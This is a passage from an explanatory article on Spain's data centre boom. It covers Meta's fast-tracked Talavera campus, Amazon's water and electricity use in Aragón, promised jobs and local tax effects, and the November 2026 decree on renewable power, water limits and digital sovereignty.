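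Regional-interest status did not exempt Meta from environmental review. The project went through a full impact assessment, although the law required only a simplified one, because Zarza Networks had asked for preliminary guidance that led to the longer procedure. Objectors also won minor changes after the cabinet had declared the project to be of regional interest. Zarza Networks redrew a cemetery extension to spare a park in Gamonal, and in 2026 the region recognised the village's ownership of some of the land.

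The Consejería de Fomento gave those affected by the redrawing of plots two months to appeal to the regional high court. Landowners cannot simply refuse to sell, as they could with an ordinary private project. Most of the main site already belonged to a state land company and the city, but the power line affects 69 other plots.

### An airport, a Dutch village and a quiet city

Aurora Gómez of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río had seen the procedure used before. When she was 15, the regional government expropriated farmland near her village, including some her grandfather had worked, for an airport at Ciudad Real. It had also declared the airport a Project of Singular Interest. Her family won fair compensation in court, but by then the airport was well under construction. No planes take off from it today. Gómez told the Green European Journal that her interest in the issue came from this experience.

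Her story about the airport is a good argument for settling disputes before construction starts, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen at Talavera. The airport failed for lack of passengers, whereas Meta would use the data centre itself and pay to build it. The more likely disappointment is that the data centre would be busy but bring the city little.

Gómez started Tu Nube Seca Mi Río to draw attention to the harm that Talavera's data centre and others in Spain might do. She says companies choose ageing, depopulated areas because they expect little opposition there. These are Gómez's arguments, and Peirano's own view of the Talavera project is not documented here.

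Campaigners had already beaten Meta in the Netherlands. The company negotiated with officials in the small town of Zeewolde for months before residents heard of its plan to use farmland for the country's largest data centre. Susan Schaap led a campaign against it, most residents objected to its demand for energy, and Meta gave up the project in 2022. The Green European Journal presents Talavera as part of a move south by companies that had met resistance elsewhere. That may be true of the industry, but Talavera was not simply a replacement for Zeewolde, because Meta's consultants were already surveying birds at the Spanish site in the winter of 2021–22, before Meta gave up the Dutch plan.

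No comparable movement has formed in Talavera. Pinero doubts that the project will do much for local people, but he said it faced practically no public opposition, partly because politicians and the company had kept its drawbacks out of the debate. "People are hopeful because it's going to bring jobs," he said. Unemployment in the area was 24%, and the population had been shrinking for decades.

Local politicians have mostly argued about who can approve the project faster. Emiliano García-Page, the regional president, called it "impeccable" after the environmental impact declaration, according to Toledo Diario. Talavera's mayor promised to issue the building licences faster than the region had issued its own permits, according to elDiario.es' *El alcalde de Talavera echa leña política al futuro 'data center'* (2026).

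### Jobs and promises

The company justifies the project mainly by its economic benefits. Zarza Networks' *Proyecto de Singular Interés Meta Data Center Campus* (2024), a summary of the approved plan, puts the investment at about €750 million, down from the €1.1 billion Meta first announced. The company expects an average of 300 direct jobs during ten years of construction and 250 permanent ones afterwards. It also expects the finished campus to add €60 million a year to the regional economy, including spending by suppliers and staff.

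That works out at €3 million of investment for each permanent job. If Talavera has a workforce of about 40,000, filling all 250 jobs with local people would reduce unemployment by roughly 0.6 percentage points. This is worth having in a poor city, but falls far short of the rescue some residents hope for.

Meta also promises to support enough renewable generation to match all the electricity the campus uses, and to restore more water than it consumes. The water promise is now easy to keep. If it covers only consumption, the company has to restore little more than 2 million litres a year. Even if it covers everything the data centre withdraws, 40.6 million litres is a small amount for a river restoration project. Pinero would care whether the water goes back into the Alberche, and whether it is there in late August.

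## Is Talavera typical of Spain, and what has the government done?

Talavera resembles Spain's other large data centre projects in its fast-track permits, its promises of jobs and its water use, but it is a small part of the boom. Most of the announced investment is in Aragón, where Amazon's planned expansion alone would use more electricity than the whole region does now. In November 2026 the Spanish government adopted a decree that pushes large data centres towards newly built renewable power and limits their water use per unit of computing. The decree's rules on digital sovereignty are much narrower than those in the August draft.

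### Why companies choose Spain

Land is cheap in Spanish regions that people have been leaving for decades, and electricity has cost less than in much of Europe. During the energy crisis of 2021 to 2023, Spain and Portugal capped the price of gas for their power stations. *Periferias de la nube aragonesa*, a study of data centres in Aragón by Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez, says that this gave Spain a strong advantage. Spain also leads Europe in long-term contracts for renewable power, and in 2024 Amazon's Spanish projects accounted for 12% of the European total.

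Submarine cables provide fast links to other continents. Two of the newer transatlantic ones, Marea (part-owned by Meta and Microsoft) and Google's Grace Hopper, come ashore near Bilbao. Even the dry climate attracts companies. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, founder of The Ethical Tech Society, says in SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water* (2025), an investigation with The Guardian, that companies look for dry inland sites because low humidity reduces corrosion.

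Resistance further north may also have sent some projects south. Campaigns in the Netherlands and Ireland helped win temporary moratoria, but only Dublin's was still in force in 2025. According to Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez, no campaign has closed a data centre that was already running.

Counts of Spain's data centres differ, partly because a campus can count as one or several. Amazon's first sites in Aragón appear as three data centres in some sources and as a single project in others. Trade directories that include small server rooms list well over a hundred in Spain. The Madrid region had 40 in service and 15 under construction in August 2026, according to its government, the Comunidad de Madrid (2026). A year earlier, the same government put the region's share of Spain's installed capacity at 54%.

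Power is a better measure of the boom. Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez give 314 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity at the end of 2024, and a forecast of 2,800 MW within ten years in Madrid, Barcelona and Aragón. Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos a una semana* (2026) reports that by November 2026 developers held grid permits for 15,000 MW, with another 20,000 MW in the queue. In its AI strategy, the government expects only 3,500 to 4,000 MW of demand by 2030.

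If data centres used all 15 GW around the clock, they would consume about 131 TWh a year, more than half of Spain's current electricity use. Developers will probably never build many of these projects, since a grid permit is valuable in itself. Talavera's 240 MW equals 1.6% of the 15 GW.

### Amazon's water and electricity in Aragón

Aragón has attracted about €48 billion, or 70%, of the data centre investment announced in Spain between 2019 and 2025. Most of this investment has only been promised. In May 2025, only Amazon's first project was running. Microsoft had postponed the completion of its sites from 2035 to 2040, and Meta had expressed doubts about a data centre that the regional government had announced on its behalf.

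SourceMaterial reported that Amazon's three planned data centres, each next to an existing one, were licensed to use about 756 million litres of water a year, enough to irrigate more than 200 hectares of maize. That comparison assumes less than 4 million litres per hectare, which is low for maize in such a dry place. At 6 million litres per hectare, the water would irrigate about 126 hectares.

In December 2024 Amazon asked for 48% more water, which would raise the maximum at each of its three complexes from 36.4 to 53.9 million litres a year. *La huella que dejan las nubes* (Bajo Erro, Pérez de la Mora and Félix López, 2025), a discussion paper for Oxfam, treats the request as a change to the expansion plan, but SourceMaterial says it concerned the existing data centres. If SourceMaterial is right, the 162 million litres for the three complexes come on top of the 756 million. If the Oxfam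 paper is right, the licences allow nearly five times as much water as Amazon expects to need.

On the lower figures, each complex would use about as much water as Meta's at Talavera, which would take 40.6 million litres. The increase of 17.5 million litres is small, enough to irrigate about three hectares. Amazon's reason for it is more worrying, because the company expected climate change to bring more heatwaves, when its cooling and farmers' crops would both need extra water. The regional government had already provisionally approved the expansion, and it gave final approval in August 2025 despite objections from environmental groups.

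The effect on electricity is much larger. Eight organisations that objected in January 2025 estimated that the expansion would use more than 10,800 gigawatt-hours a year, which exceeds Aragón's total electricity use in 2023. That is an average of about 1,230 MW, or five times the full load of the Talavera data centre. In its energy plan, the regional government expects data centres to account for half of Aragón's energy demand by 2030.

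Politicians in Aragón have long complained that the region exports half the electricity it produces. If that is roughly right, Aragón exports about as much electricity as it consumes, and Amazon's expansion could use all of those exports. About 90% of the electricity Aragón generated in 2024 was renewable. Unless developers build new plants, the regions that now import this electricity would then have to replace it, at least partly with gas.

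Local energy companies see this demand as an opportunity. Of the eight developers in Aragón from outside the technology industry, six come from the energy sector. They had built wind and solar farms faster than local demand grew, and the grid could not carry all the surplus to other regions. Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez call this a "double bottleneck", which a large nearby customer helps to relieve.

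This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that data centres take clean power from everyone else, because electricity that cannot leave Aragón is no use to a household in Madrid. But it holds only when Aragón has surplus power. A data centre also runs on windless nights, and a stronger grid would let other regions use the same power.

### Jobs, taxes and town halls

Amazon's first three data centres came with a promise of 1,300 jobs. A year after they opened, a press report put the staff at 150 to 225, and a year after that Amazon said only that it was over 100. Part of the gap may be because such promises often include builders and suppliers. Even so, Meta's forecast for Talavera looks optimistic by comparison. Meta expects to employ 250 permanent staff at one 240 MW campus, while Amazon had fewer at three sites with a combined 250 MW of computing capacity.

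Amazon's expansion comes with a promise of 6,800 more jobs. If its five new data centres each employed as many people as the first three, they would have about 170 to 375 permanent staff in total. The new centres will be bigger, so this estimate is probably too low, but they seem unlikely to create anywhere near 6,800 jobs unless construction and suppliers are counted.

The Oxfam paper takes most of its findings on Aragón from a report by Aurora Gómez of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, who opposes the projects, but its staff numbers come from the press and Amazon. The paper also concedes that data centres in Aragón are not yet clearly competing with local people for resources.

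Amazon's projects have the status of a General Interest Plan of Aragón (PIGA), which is similar to a Project of Singular Interest in Castilla-La Mancha. PIGA status halves the time for permits and exempts the developer from the municipal construction tax and the building-licence fee, which together come to about 5% of a project's budget. Villanueva de Gállego, one of the host towns, objected that it would lose €3.5 million. At 5%, that implies a budget of €70 million, far below the announced investment, probably because most of the money goes on servers and other equipment that the tax does not cover.

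Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez found that building data centres brought host towns work, tax revenue and customers for local businesses, though many of the workers and contractors came from elsewhere. They are less sure about the benefits once a data centre is running.

Town halls also have more influence than the law suggests. The energy and mining company Samca wanted its plan for data centres at Luceni to include upgrades to wind farms in neighbouring municipalities. The mayors of those municipalities objected because they would have lost tax revenue, and the company took the upgrades out. At Villamayor de Gállego, the council accepted Microsoft's data centre but opposed a second one that the property company Azora announced without consulting it. The regional government offered to mediate and said it would redraw the plan if necessary. In April 2025 Aragón's parliament voted unanimously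 to set up a commission to study the effects of data centres.

### Farms, and Madrid's 90%

The Aragonese government told SourceMaterial that data centres' effect on water resources was "imperceptible". That is fair for the region as a whole. Aragón irrigates roughly 400,000 hectares, so the water needed for 126 hectares is about 0.03% of what its farms use. Spanish farms use about 15 trillion litres a year, and Amazon's 756 million litres would be about 0.005% of that.

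But a town can't draw on the national total. El Burgo de Ebro, a village of about 2,500 people, has one of Amazon's complexes. At 53.9 million litres a year, the complex would use as much water as about 1,100 people use at home. If it used a third of the 756 million litres, that would match the home use of 5,000 people, twice the village's population. Its share of local water use would be higher still in a heatwave, because Amazon uses water for cooling mainly on the hottest days.

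Chechu Sánchez, a farmer in northern Aragón, told SourceMaterial that the data centres' water would come from people like him. They would probably use too little to noticeably reduce his supply in a normal year. In a drought, the effect would depend on whether the authorities restrict data centres as well as farms, and groups that objected to Amazon's expansion complained that nothing in the plan would make the company suspend operations.

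Miguel López-Valverde, Madrid's regional minister for digitalisation, said in August 2026 that new cooling systems had cut data centres' water intensity by up to 90%. That is believable for a single site, since Meta cut its forecast water use at Talavera by 80% when it switched to dry cooling. But "up to" describes the best case, and intensity is water use per unit of computing, not total use. Even if every new data centre in Madrid, Barcelona and Aragón used 90% less water per megawatt than the existing ones, growth from 314 to 2,800 MW would increase data centres' total water use there by about 80%.

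López-Valverde also said that the new data centres need less electricity for cooling. This may well be true compared with buildings from decades ago. Between two new designs, though, the one that uses less water usually needs more electricity, especially in a Madrid summer.

### The decree

An earlier draft decree on data centres stalled in September 2025. Madrid's government had objected that it tied grid access to environmental duties that no other EU country imposed. The government tried again in August 2026, and the cabinet approved Royal Decree 1032/2026 on 20 November. It is now in force. BOE sin paja's *España activa el nuevo marco de centros de datos* (2026), a summary of the text from the official gazette, shows how far it differs from the draft that the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced:

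| | Draft (August) | Decree (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Over 1 MW | 10 MW or more |
| Renewable power | 80% from new plants, matched hour by hour | The same percentages, with payments for any shortfall |
| Digital sovereignty | All operators covered | Only systems in the top category of Spain's National Security Scheme |
| Penalties | Higher grid charges, then loss of grid access | Up to €25 per megawatt-hour for too little new supply and €16 for poor hourly matching |

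Hourly matching accounts for windless nights, which annual matching leaves out. Meta has promised to match all of Talavera's electricity with renewable generation, but under the decree the timing of that generation would also matter.

Until an EU labelling scheme takes over, probably in August 2027, a data centre may use at most 0.1 litres of water per kWh, and its total electricity use may be at most 1.25 times that of its computers. The water limit rules out full evaporative cooling, which takes about 1.5 litres per kWh, but the projects described here would meet it. Talavera would need about 0.02 litres per kWh at full load. Amazon's expansion would need about 0.07 even if it used all the water its licence allows, or slightly more if only the computers' electricity counts.

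The limit applies to litres per kWh, so it does not restrict total water use. If all 15 GW ran continuously at 0.1 litres per kWh, they would use about 13 billion litres a year, which is still less than 0.1% of what Spanish farms use. The limit is also an annual average, so it does little to reduce peak water use on an August afternoon.

The government's main concern was electricity bills. If demand grows faster than renewable supply, gas-fired power stations run longer and raise the price for everyone. The decree is meant to avoid an increase of €5 billion, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026).

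Much of the industry opposes the government's decree on data centres. The trade body Spain DC calls it a de facto ban and is taking it to court, according to Qué!'s *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). Madrid and Aragón have also announced legal challenges. In October the government had offered easier energy rules to data centres that agree to be the first to lose power when the grid is short. The industry called this discriminatory, and one critic compared it to being allowed to choose the rope for your own hanging, as reported in El Español's *El sector de los centros de datos rechaza el remozado 'decretazo'* (2026).

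"Ban" seems too strong for the energy rules, because an operator can pay instead of complying. If the payments apply to the missing 80%, a data centre that failed both tests completely would pay up to about €33 for each megawatt-hour it used. That is over half of a wholesale price of €60, a heavy cost but not enough to make every project impossible. Economía Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) claims in its headline that the decree threatens €67 billion of investment. That is nearly all the investment companies had announced in Spain by 2025, so the figure would be right only if hardly any of that investment could go ahead.

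The legal objections may be more serious. The Council of State, which advises the government on the legality of its decrees, disagreed with the text on more than ten points, according to El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos a una semana* (2026). The cabinet approved the decree nine days before the general election of 29 November, and a later government could amend or repeal it without a vote in parliament.

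Some critics wanted a stronger decree. Fundación Renovables' *Alegaciones al proyecto del Real Decreto* (2026) said its comments on the August draft were meant to make the decree effective and ambitious. The Oxfam paper goes further and proposes limits on total water and electricity use, with moratoria where water is scarce or the grid is full.

### How the decree compares with Peirano's demands

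The government's reasoning on sovereignty is close to Peirano's. According to BOE sin paja, one reason for the decree is that companies from outside the EU control over 80% of European cloud services. European politicians have made this argument for years, so the resemblance is not evidence that she influenced the decree. This comparison uses her 2022 working paper, not any comments by her on the decree or the sites in Aragón and Madrid.

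In that paper she defined sovereignty over a network as the right to enter, intervene in, regulate and inspect it. The decree goes furthest on regulation, since it sets conditions that American companies must meet to use the Spanish grid. The August draft also gave the state a strong way to intervene, because an operator that broke the sovereignty rules could eventually lose its grid connection. But control over the connection gives officials no say in what the servers do.

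The draft would have made every data centre above 500 kilowatts report its energy and water figures to the environment ministry for annual publication. That could have given residents what Peirano wanted, but the draft tied the reporting to EU rules that keep each site's figures confidential. It also did not give the public or independent researchers a right to examine the software or data inside the centres.

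The final decree cut the draft's protections against foreign access to data more than any other part. The draft required every operator to be established in the EU, to keep the site's operating data there, and to guard against requests from foreign authorities that EU law does not allow. The final decree applies such protections only to the most sensitive public systems. Ministry files in that category should be safer from the US CLOUD Act, although an American parent company would still be subject to it. Most businesses and private users gain nothing from these rules.

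Neither version includes anything like Peirano's most radical proposal, a forced sale of the big technology companies' European operations. Even the draft required only that the operator be established in the EU. An American company can meet that condition through a local subsidiary, and Meta already has one for Talavera, called Zarza Networks.
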